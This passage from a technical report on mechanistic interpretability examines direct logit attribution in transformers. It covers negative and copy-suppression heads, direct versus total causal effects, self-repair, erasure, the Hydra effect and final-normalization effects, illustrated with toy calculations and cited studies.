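The denominator omits the MLPs, the embedding and the rest of the prompt, so a share of 60% says nothing about how much of the logit the two instructions explain. A more serious problem arises when the denominator is negative:

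| *C*_A | *C*_B | Sum | *S*_A | *S*_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 150% | −50% |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | 150% | −50% |

Instruction A favors the token the model chose in the first row and opposes it in the second, but the shares are the same in both rows. Comparing *S*_A with *S*_B therefore ranks the instructions backward when the sum is negative.

In *Who is In Charge?*, the two contributions have opposite signs on 25.6% of the prompts that set a system instruction against a user's request, and on 16.4% of those that contrast what a majority and a minority of people do. A negative sum doesn't affect these rates, because dividing both contributions by the same number can't change whether their signs match. But a negative sum does affect the finding that the system instruction has the larger share on only 6.5% of prompts, while the majority's instruction does on 71.0%.

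The study also counts a "win" for the preferred instruction when its share is positive and the other's is negative. When the contributions have opposite signs, the one with the larger magnitude always has the positive share, even if it opposes the chosen token. The win rates are 10.9% for system instructions and 71.7% for the majority's. These must be percentages of the opposite-sign cases, not of all prompts as the table's caption says, because only 16.4% of prompts have opposite signs. Reporting *C*_A and *C*_B in logits would show whether each contribution supports or opposes the chosen token.

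*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* reports that attention heads account for less than 15% of "total logit variance", but it gives no formula and doesn't say how it handles covariance. The models have two layers with four heads each and predict whether an elliptic curve has rank 0 or 1. In absolute value, the second layer's MLP contributes on average 3.2 times as much as the first layer's MLP and 7.5 times as much as a single head. If each head contributes 1 unit, the first MLP contributes 2.3, the second 7.5, and the eight heads together 8. The heads then make up about 45% of the summed absolute contributions but only about 11% of the summed squares. This is a rough estimate from averages, but it shows that a figure of "less than 15%" is compatible with heads that make up a large share of the total absolute contribution.

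### Negative heads

Negative contributions sometimes come from a component with a specific function. In GPT-2 small, for example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head number) lower the correct name's logit in the name task. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. To test whether the heads do this for names in general, they passed the model's early representation of a name through each head and reversed the sign of the output. The name was then among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They speculated that these heads help the model hedge, because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

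McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, then studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and described what it does in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to that earlier appearance.
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

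The head's weights fit this description. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also replaced everything the head does outside the three steps with averages. This changed the model's output probabilities 76.9% less than replacing the head's entire direct output with its average.

The head seemed harmful in the name task because it suppresses the token that earlier heads copy, which in that task is the right answer. On ordinary text the copied token is often wrong, and suppressing it reduces the model's average prediction error. Removing the head's direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident, although McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason such heads form.

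Dropping negative terms hides all of this. If H2 is a head of this kind, its share of the positive part is 0% whether it writes −3 or nothing. H1 and M alone would put A ahead by 6 logits, with a probability of 99.8%. H2 lowers that probability to 95.3%, but the shares would not show that H2 is responsible. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the same formula would give attention 0% in both groups and hide its negative contribution to the forbidden word.

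A check on overall performance may not reveal that negative heads were left out. Wang and colleagues kept a set of 26 heads, replaced the other heads with averages, and got within 0.46 logits of the model's average logit difference of 3.56. A simpler set without the negative heads came even closer, within 0.1. It began to behave differently from the full model only when they removed more heads from both. The missing negative heads may not fully explain this difference, since the simpler set also lacked the backup heads that take over when the main name-copying heads are missing.

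Later work has found suppressing heads in other models, where they often help directly with the task. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied the name task in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, they selected the suppressing head whose replacement with an average most reduced the preference for the correct name. These heads attend to the second mention of the wrong name and lower that name's logit, with direct projections of −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27. Their contributions are negative for the wrong name's logit but positive for the correct name's lead, so a rule that drops negative terms would discard these heads when explaining the logit and keep them when explaining the lead.

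Dahiya and Blondin also found that copying develops before suppression. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranks the correct name above the wrong one on only 32% of prompts. Its copying heads already promote the repeated name, but the later suppressor's projection is only −0.03. Giving only that suppressor head its final weights at this stage moved the average logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85. The two computations become important in the same order in two separately trained GPT-2 models. This order fits one of McDougall and colleagues' proposed explanations, that negative heads form to correct naive copying. That explanation doesn't fit every case. In the small models of *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and can't read its output, but still seems to help calibrate it.

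Models sometimes apply a rule by lowering logits. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses DLA on a model that fills in a grid with the rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku. Some heads specialize in one part of the grid and lower the logits of digits already present there. Removing the negative terms would leave little of the rule against repeating a digit. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found a related effect in Gemma 3-12B. Replacing five heads' outputs with their outputs on the same prompt without the negation moved the model's preference 21.4% of the way back toward the original answer, compared with 2.1% for random sets of heads.

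*Through the Looking Glass* looked for dedicated suppression but did not find it. It compared pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. The losing token's net contribution stayed positive in at least 95% of pairs, so it usually lost because the winner got a stronger push. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the loser made it win in only 8% to 26% of pairs, no more than for an arbitrary token. These results don't rule out copy suppression, which involves a whole head and occurs when a model is about to repeat a word. The search removed single neurons and channels, in passages chosen only for their matching endings. The results do suggest that many negative contributions have no specific suppressive role, and an analyst can't tell from the sign alone which ones do.

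## What causal claim does a component's direct contribution support?

In the toy model, H2 lowers A's lead over B by 3 logits. Suppose that it does so because it reads H1's output, and that it always contributes −0.6 times H1's contribution to the difference. H1 contributes 5 on this prompt, so H2 contributes −3. (This rule replaces the earlier simplification that H2 contributes −3 on every prompt.)

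Removing H1 now takes away the 5 logits it gives A and changes H2's contribution from −3 to 0, because H2 has nothing to read. A's lead falls from 3 to 1, a loss of 2 logits, although DLA credits H1 with 5. Both figures describe the effect of removing H1, which is 5 if H2's output is held fixed and 2 if H2 is allowed to respond.

### Three ways to intervene on a component

McGrath and colleagues treat a language model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each component to every later one that takes its output as input. They know every connection in this graph and can set any component's output to any value, whereas causal graphs in most sciences are partly guesswork. They define three effects of changing a component's output, each measured against the original run.

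| Run | H1 | H2 | M | A's lead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | −3 | 1 | 3 | |
| Total effect: remove H1 and let H2 respond | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Direct effect: remove H1 but hold H2 at its original output | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| Indirect effect: keep H1 but give H2 the output it would have without H1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | +3 |

The embedding contributes 0 to the lead in every row. Removing something that helps A lowers A's lead, so the changes have the opposite sign to the contributions. H1's direct contribution is therefore 5, its indirect contribution is −3, and its total contribution is 2.

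When H1 is deleted, A remains more likely than B, with a probability of 73%. Predicting the effect of the deletion from H1's direct contribution would give A a probability of 12% and make B the more likely answer.

Papers differ in how they use the word "indirect". In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call the result of patching a single component its natural indirect effect, because they treat a change to the prompt as the cause, and that change reaches the output through the component. In this report, the cause is a change to the component itself, so the same experiment measures a total effect.

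### Why a contribution is a direct effect

With the normalization frozen, A's lead is the sum of the components' contributions, (*u*_A − *u*_B) · *ĉ*ⱼ, where *ĉ*ⱼ is component *j*'s normalized output. Now replace component *i*'s output with some other vector, written *ĉ*ᵢ′ after the same normalization, and hold every other component at its original output. Subtracting the old lead from the new one cancels every term except component *i*'s:

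direct effect = (*u*_A − *u*_B) · *ĉ*ᵢ′ − (*u*_A − *u*_B) · *ĉ*ᵢ

The direct effect is the replacement's contribution minus the original's. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, its contribution is zero, so the direct effect is the original component's contribution with its sign reversed. McGrath and colleagues derive this result for RMSNorm, though they omit the minus sign and write the two quantities as equal. The result also holds for LayerNorm, because the final bias adds the same amount to the lead before and after the replacement and cancels.

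With any other baseline, the direct effect is the baseline's contribution minus the component's original contribution. If H1's average contribution over similar prompts is 4, then replacing H1's output with its average has a direct effect of 4 − 5 = −1. The total effect is smaller in size, at −0.4, because H2 would then contribute −0.6 × 4 = −2.4, which leaves a lead of 2.6.

DLA therefore supports a causal claim, even though the analyst never intervenes on the model. The claim is about a model in which H1 writes nothing but the output of every later component stays the same. In the toy model, H2 would still subtract 60% of the signal H1 used to write. Deleting H1 and running the model normally would not produce that state.

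Direct effects are still worth measuring because they separate what a component writes from how later components use it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that they give the clearest mechanistic picture of a part's role. The paper uses gradients to measure direct effects between parts inside the network. A gradient estimates how much a small change in one part would change another. An ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect influence, so the method blocks the gradient from passing through any third part.

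Researchers can also measure a direct effect by experiment. Wang and colleagues designed a technique called path patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen paths. Their paths from a head to the logits may pass through MLPs but not through other heads. If an MLP responds to the head's output, this form of path patching includes the response in the head's direct effect, whereas DLA attributes it to the MLP.

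Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used a stricter version that also holds the later MLPs fixed, which matches the definition in the table. For the most important neurons in one MLP of GPT-2 small, this method gave essentially the same patterns as simple projections through the unembedding, differing only in magnitude. The projections ignored the final normalization, which could explain the difference.

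### When the normalization moves

As long as the scale is frozen, direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect, however complicated the response of later components is. This is because the total effect is the sum of all the changes in contribution, and each change belongs either to the component we altered or to a later one that responded.

The real scale, however, depends on every component, so removing one changes the others' contributions. If removing H1 lowers the scale by a fifth, every remaining contribution is divided by 0.8.

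| Effect of removing H1 | Scale frozen | Scale falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −5.5 |
| Indirect | +3 | +3 |
| Direct plus indirect | −2 | −2.5 |
| Total | −2 | −1.75 |

In the last column, the sum of the direct and indirect effects differs from the total by 0.75 logits. This difference is an interaction, because it arises only when H1 and H2 change together. H2's −3 has a larger effect once H1 is removed, so removing H2's contribution as well helps A by more than 3 logits. For a closely related way of splitting effects, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is zero when the output is a linear function of the changes plus a constant.

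*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), a general paper on causal analysis, gives a formula that holds even when the direct and indirect effects do not add up to the total effect. The total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the direct effect of undoing it. To find the direct effect of undoing the removal, we start with both H1 and H2 contributing nothing, then restore H1 while holding H2 at 0. With the moving scale, the lead rises from 1.25 to 6, a gain of 4.75. Subtracting this gain from the indirect effect of 3 gives the correct total of −1.75.

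### What the direct path leaves out

A component can affect the next token directly only if it writes at the position from which the model predicts that token. If it writes at an earlier position, an attention head has to carry its output forward, and DLA attributes the resulting contribution to that head. A component that identifies the subject of a sentence at a position several words earlier therefore has no direct contribution, even if the answer depends on it.

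Early components at the final position tend to have small direct contributions too. In the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effects. They describe a general pattern in which components in the middle of a computation have high indirect effects and those at the end have high direct effects. Ranking components by logit share therefore favors late components over earlier ones whose effects are mostly indirect.

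The three sources of error that Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, list for their own method give a useful account of what goes missing. They look for attention heads that find an answer in a long text when the answer can't simply be copied from the words the head attends to. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower", for example, and write a vector that favors "Yuki", the name of a person in the passage. They score each head by the direct contribution of its output to the answer token, without the final normalization. In order of increasing severity for early heads, the errors are:

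1. The final normalization rescales every contribution, by an amount that varies between steps of the output.
2. Later attention heads read what a head wrote, and may amplify it or cancel it.
3. Later MLPs transform what a head wrote, so an output that doesn't favor the answer when the head writes it may come to favor it afterward.

Freezing the scale at its recorded value corrects the rescaling error but not the other two, because both concern the responses of later components, which a direct effect excludes by definition. For example, H2 is a later head that partly cancels H1's contribution. If H2's factor were −1.2 instead of −0.6, H1's total contribution would be 5 − 6 = −1, and DLA would give the wrong sign for H1's overall influence.

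Gema and colleagues regard rescaling and later attention as linear, so they think a tuned lens can in principle correct for both. A tuned lens is a set of learned linear maps (each plus a constant), one per layer, that turn the residual stream at that layer into a good estimate of the final prediction. In the toy model, the right correction would multiply H1's contribution by 0.4, turning 5 into 2. When Gema and colleagues applied a tuned lens to Gemma-3-27B, the high-scoring heads were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60, but they now included two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had ranked too low.

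The correction has limits even for attention. A later head's output is a linear function of its input only while its attention pattern stays fixed, and an earlier head can change that pattern. The lens is also trained to predict the model's output rather than to reproduce the effect of an intervention, so it may credit information that is only correlated with the answer.

MLPs are nonlinear, and GPT-2 small has a clear example of a computation that depends on this. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model puts most of its probability on numbers above 32. Hanna and colleagues found that attention heads in the middle layers attend to the start year and copy it to the final position. When they projected these heads' outputs onto the vocabulary, the highest-scoring token was the start year, which is a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then raise the logits of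 exactly the years after the start year.

DLA attributes most of the direct support for the right answers to these MLPs and shows the heads mainly promoting a wrong one. But an MLP can't read from earlier positions, so it has to get the start year from the heads. Hanna and colleagues compared their circuit with others of similar size and location, and those that included none of its attention heads performed very badly. A low or negative share for components like these heads accurately describes their direct effect but is a poor guide to whether the model needs them.

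### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

Heads that control where other heads attend are even harder to find from direct contributions. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found one in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave the model multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark and studied how it converts its selected answer into the matching letter, A to D.

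The model has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Lieberum and colleagues calculated each component's direct contribution to the correct letter, relative to its average contribution to the four letters, over 128 prompts. Just 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the summed positive contributions.

An experiment seemed to confirm that these 45 components were the important ones. The researchers ran the model on one question, replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from another question, and checked whether the model now gave the second question's letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that the 45 components work out the answer, because the copied outputs included the results of computation that the rest of the model had already done on the second question.

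Lieberum and colleagues then patched the components one at a time to measure total effects, which tracked the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this. Head 18 in layer 24, by contrast, had a small direct effect and a very large total effect.

Some of the 45 components are "correct letter" heads, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output. Where a head attends depends on how a vector computed at the current position, called a query, compares with vectors at earlier positions, called keys. Head 18 in layer 24, which comes before the correct letter heads, attends to the last words of the correct answer's text and brings information from there to the final position, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. Patching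 only the link from this head to their queries had the largest and most consistent effect on whether they attended to the right letter.

DLA credits the logits to the correct letter heads because they write the letter. The earlier head can have its effect without writing anything that resembles "A" or "C". It happened to be on the list of 45, but its small direct contribution did not reflect how much depended on it.

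Lieberum and colleagues recommend checking that a component with a large direct effect also has a large total effect, since later components may cancel its output. They tried this check on the 45 components but abandoned it. Total effects varied widely between prompts, and nearly all were negative when the correct letter was B, which the researchers could not explain.

### When direct and total effect agree

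A component's direct and total effects are equal if no later component responds to it in a way that changes the logits being compared, and if the final normalization stays nearly the same. In the toy model, M meets the first condition because it comes last. Removing it lowers A's lead by exactly the 1 logit it contributes, as long as the normalization scale doesn't change. H2 also meets the first condition, because M contributes 1 logit whether or not H2 is present.

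In a real transformer, only the last MLP is certain to have nothing after it that could respond. But the two conditions can conflict near the end of the model. Lieberum and colleagues found that patching a single component usually changed the final scale very little, because the last few layers supply most of the stream's size. They warn that the change may not be small when the output of one of those last layers is replaced with zeros. Removing the components with the fewest others after them may therefore disturb the normalization most. Replacing an output with one from a similar prompt should disturb it less, because the two outputs are likely to be similar in size.

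A head's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it even when the head is near the end of the model. In their study of wrong plus and minus signs, Agarwal and colleagues found that one head in layer 36 of Phi-4 directly contributed 2.89 logits to the wrong sign's lead on determinant problems, more than any of the model's MLP layers. Zeroing that head lowered the lead by only 0.46 logits, and the effect disappeared when the experiment was repeated. Later components or the normalization must have made up the difference, possibly through the self-repair that the next section covers. In Gemma-3-27B, the heads they examined in layer 60 contributed almost exactly zero logits directly. On calculus problems, zeroing one of these heads still lowered the wrong sign's lead by 0.45 logits, and zeroing another raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act only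 through later MLPs.

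## Why does removing a component change the logit by a different amount from its contribution?

H1 contributes 5 logits to A's lead over B, but removing it costs A only 2. The other 3 logits are an example of self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda define as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For H1, this is −2 − (−5) = 3. The word suggests a model that reacts to damage, but the formula measures only a mismatch between two numbers, and quite different processes can cause it. In the toy model, the cause is H2, which was cancelling 60% of H1's contribution and stops when H1 is gone. Suppose instead that H2 always contributes −3, and that M contributes 4 rather than 1 whenever H1 is missing:

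| Component | Intact model | H1 removed, H2 stops cancelling | H1 removed, M takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head H1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Head H2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| MLP M | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **A's lead** | **3** | **1** | **1** |

A leads by 1 logit after the removal in both cases, so the size of the loss doesn't reveal which of them happened.

McGrath and colleagues express the contrast in two equations, *x* = *u* and *y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*). The component *x* copies an input *u*, *y* is the output, and *f* is everything downstream of *x*. Removing the component sets *x* to 0.

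Erasure: *f*(*x*, *u*) = −*x*

Self-repair: *f*(*x*, *u*) = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise

With erasure, *y* is 0 whether or not *x* is present. With self-repair, *y* is always *u*. In both cases, *x* has a direct contribution of *u* and a total effect of zero. But under erasure nothing that *x* writes ever reaches the output, while under self-repair *x* supplies the whole output until someone removes it. (McGrath and colleagues use "self-repair" here only for the second process. Rushing and Nanda's formula covers both.)

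### Erasure

Elhage and colleagues speculated that a network might undo its own work to free up room in the residual stream, by clearing out information that later layers don't use. The stream is narrow compared with the number of components that write to it. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 MLPs has 3,072 neurons, and they all share a stream of 768 numbers per position.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 numbers. They describe erasure as a sequence of steps. One component writes to the stream, others read what it wrote, and a later component then reads it too and writes the negative. To follow a component's output through the model, they used the projection ratio:

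PR(*a*, *b*) = *a* · *b* / ‖*b*‖²

Here *b* is the component's output and *a* is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains all of the output, and 0 means none of it remains.

On 300 samples of training text, the output of head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) had a ratio of about 1 until the end of layer 1. The ratio fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Janiak and colleagues then set *a* to the output of each later component, so that a negative ratio meant the component was writing against L0H2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently had negative ratios. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. In the middle half of cases they removed between 70% and 113%, so they sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

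L0H2 and the six heads could also have opposite outputs because some other component drives both. To check, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute what they copy, and left it in place everywhere else. The projection ratio after layer 2's attention rose from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on this direct path. The ratio also fell after layer 2, which suggests that later components do some erasing.

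DLA lists the two sides of this exchange as separate contributions. The researchers took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples and compared L0H2's contribution to the logit difference with the contribution that the six heads made because they had read L0H2. The correlation was −0.70 and the fitted line had a slope of −0.61, so on average the six heads cancelled 61% of what L0H2 appeared to contribute. This is almost the same factor as in the toy model but lower than the 91% above. The two percentages needn't match, because the 91% concerns L0H2's own output direction and the 61% concerns the direction that separates two tokens.

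Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which DLA is misleading. They chose four tokens whose unembedding vectors line up with L0H2's output: "bottom", "State", "Church" and the double underscore used in Python code. For each token, they wrote a prompt that makes it the natural continuation, such as a sentence about something in a cupboard that is either on the top or on the "bottom". DLA gives L0H2 a sizable contribution to the right answer on all four. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its contribution stayed about the same, while the same replacement drastically changed the contributions of the other heads that contributed most to these prompts.

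The researchers conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these four predictions. More precisely, L0H2 makes the same direct contribution whatever the text is. That contribution is close to nothing when measured from L0H2's average output, but it is real when measured from zero, and the six erasing heads cancel much of it. The conclusion therefore depends partly on the choice of baseline. The example shows that DLA can mislead, but not how often, because the researchers searched for tokens that would produce the effect. They recommend testing prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions average out, and using activation patching alongside DLA.

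A negative contribution is not enough to establish erasure. Rushing and Nanda use the term only when there is a causal link between the component that writes and the component that cancels. The sign alone is weak evidence, because in *Through the Looking Glass* even a token that loses to a competitor has almost the same ratio of negative to positive contributions as the competitor, within 0.02 in every model.

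A later component may cancel part of what an earlier one contributes to the logit. Removing the earlier component also stops the cancelling, and Rushing and Nanda call the resulting gain anti-erasure. If a head contributes *x* logits and a later component responds by contributing −0.7*x*, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*. They found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, a single neuron among the last layer's 11,008 made up for at least a tenth of that direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

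GELU-4L is a tiny research model, and Llama-7B and Pythia-160M date from 2023. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence by comparing what successive layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tends to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's output. The cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones, averages about −0.2 and goes as low as −0.4. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, a value below −0.1 would be at least six standard deviations from the expected value of 0. The pattern doesn't appear between layers further apart, or in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

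A cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer removes 20% of the first layer's output only if both layers write vectors of the same length. This is because the projection ratio equals the cosine times the length of the later vector divided by the length of the earlier one.

Patrawala and colleagues tested for a causal link by scaling one layer's output, only in the input to the next layer, from zero to double its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector, which looks like compensation rather than erasure. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use.

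Patrawala and colleagues also found that the reversal is selective. For small changes in its input, the next layer almost exactly cancels some of the main directions in the previous layer's output and strengthens others by about half. They suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the next, with more context, removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this idea. Their results don't show how many logits get erased, because they measured directions in the residual stream rather than effects on tokens. The pattern is also strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, where direct contributions tend to be small.

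### The Hydra effect

In the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that replacing a layer's output lowered the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution to it, for most prompts and layers. The drop should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because replacing the output also deprives later layers of their input. The comparison used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and the two measures were poorly correlated outside the late layers.

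To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every later layer's contribution before and after each replacement. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token's logit, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many late MLPs lower the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the replacement.

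The total compensation for removing a layer is the sum of the changes in later layers, calculated for each prompt. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation is, while the slope of the fitted line measures how much of the loss is restored. That slope is below 1 for every layer after the 13th. In the middle layers, where the effect is strongest, later changes restore about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that contributes 1 logit lowers the final logit by only about 0.3.

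The 70% combines two processes. When McGrath and colleagues removed early layers, changes in later attention layers mattered more. When they removed layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit and now lowered it less, so the response was mostly reduced erasure rather than other layers taking over the removed layer's role.

Individual heads are less predictable than whole layers. Rushing and Nanda ablated each head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text and found self-repair in many late heads, but the percentage repaired was never stable. For the same head, later components might restore almost none of the lost contribution on one token and more than all of it on the next. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

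Researchers don't agree on why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but Chinchilla shows the Hydra effect and was trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda propose the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that several heads in different layers can do the same job in response to the same cue, and that the first head to do it normally also removes the cue. Ablating that head would then leave the cue in the residual stream, where it would trigger a later head. In support, they report that the backup heads in the name task start to copy names when they receive the residual stream that the main heads would have read. As evidence against the hypothesis, they note that some heads with very basic functions don't seem to have backups.

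Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, look for the origin of compensation in the training data. They trained small transformers on two kinds of artificial sequence with similar surface statistics. Only the first kind had a hidden variable that influenced the whole sequence, so that several separate stretches of text carried evidence about the same thing. Ablating single heads produced compensation in the models trained on the first kind and almost none in the others. The result for whole layers was weaker and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Their theory also predicts more compensation than Chinchilla shows. It implies that removing one of two redundant units should not lower the correct logit on average, whereas Chinchilla recovers about 70% of the drop.

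Some circuits have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had identified for telling living things from objects in four models, then ran the same search on what was left. The search found no compact replacement in any of them, though a backup could still be spread over many components.

### Does the backup switch on, or was it already working?

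McGrath and colleagues' equation for self-repair describes a switch, since *f* is zero until *x* changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tests whether real components behave this way by varying the size of the disturbance. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave verdicts on pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement to their value on its partner, and measured at each step how much a later component supported the verdict.

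For 68 of the 81 later components, the support changed roughly in proportion to the disturbance, whereas a switch would have produced a flat line and then a jump. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 68 components, 52 had negative slopes, meaning they supported the verdict less when the main neurons supported it more. Ahmad and colleagues call these counterweights. They conclude that self-repair is only the release of an opposition that existed before the ablation.

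The toy rule that H2 contributes −0.6 times H1's contribution gives a straight line of this kind, but so does a gradual backup. If M contributed 4 − 0.6 × H1, it would contribute 1 in the intact model and 4 without H1, exactly as in the version where M takes over. H2 and M would then have the same slope and differ only in what they contribute when H1 is absent. A straight line therefore rules out a sudden switch but doesn't distinguish an eraser from a backup that grows gradually as H1's contribution shrinks. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a special selection of components, all of which write words related to truth or falsity directly to the output.

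An experiment on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows a backup fading in. The task is the name task, and the experiment reduces the output of the main heads in four equal steps, then measures how much the model also loses if a known backup head goes:

| Main heads' output removed | Lead of the correct name | Extra loss from ablating a backup | Extra loss from ablating a random head |
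|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 75% | 2.398 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

The backups already contribute somewhat in the intact model, and their importance rises in even steps to roughly double. Removing the main heads completely reduces the lead by only 0.226 logits.

One way to distinguish an eraser from a backup is to test which input it responds to. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in Pythia models and removed the main heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, so that every other component still received it. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted, then opposed the correct name less, as expected of heads that read the signal directly. The backup heads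 compensated only when the researchers ablated the main heads entirely, so they seem to respond to wider changes in the computation rather than to the missing output itself.

### Normalization

The final normalization can hide a loss even when no later component changes what it writes. Rushing and Nanda work through the case of a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP run in parallel, where nothing but the normalization comes after the head. Let *S* be the normalization scale in the intact run and *S*′ the scale after the ablation. With the scale frozen, the logit would become logit + ΔDE. The new scale multiplies this by *S*/*S*′, and subtracting the original logit gives

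Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S*′) × ΔDE

Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation changes the direct effect by −0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale has offset more than half of the head's contribution. At a ratio of about 1.035 the logit would not change, and at a larger ratio the ablation would raise it. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they replaced the output of a last-layer head in Pythia-160M with zeros, even on tokens where the head's contribution had been positive.

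The first term multiplies the whole logit, so the amount of self-repair depends on the baseline from which the logit is measured. If the target were a logit difference of 3 rather than a single logit of 15, the first term would shrink to 0.06 and the difference would fall by 0.45. Normalization therefore offsets much less of a head's contribution to a small logit difference than of its contribution to a large single logit.

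The scale tends to fall after an ablation because a head's output often points in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. For another last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on most of the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The share was 91% when the head's output was replaced with its output from other text, 99% with its average output and 100% with zero.

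Rushing and Nanda also tried to calculate what fraction of a head's direct effect the normalization restores, but small denominators were again a problem. A head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens, which produced extreme fractions that they describe as uninterpretable. They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens and limited each fraction to between 0 and 100%. The average was then around 30% across many layers.

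Capping makes this a rough guide at best. If the fractions on three tokens were −20%, 10% and 900%, their mean would be 297% uncapped and 37% when limited to between 0% and 100%, and neither mean describes any of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda say that one could partly read their 30% as the share of cases in which the normalization restores more than the head's whole direct effect. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a measurement of its size.

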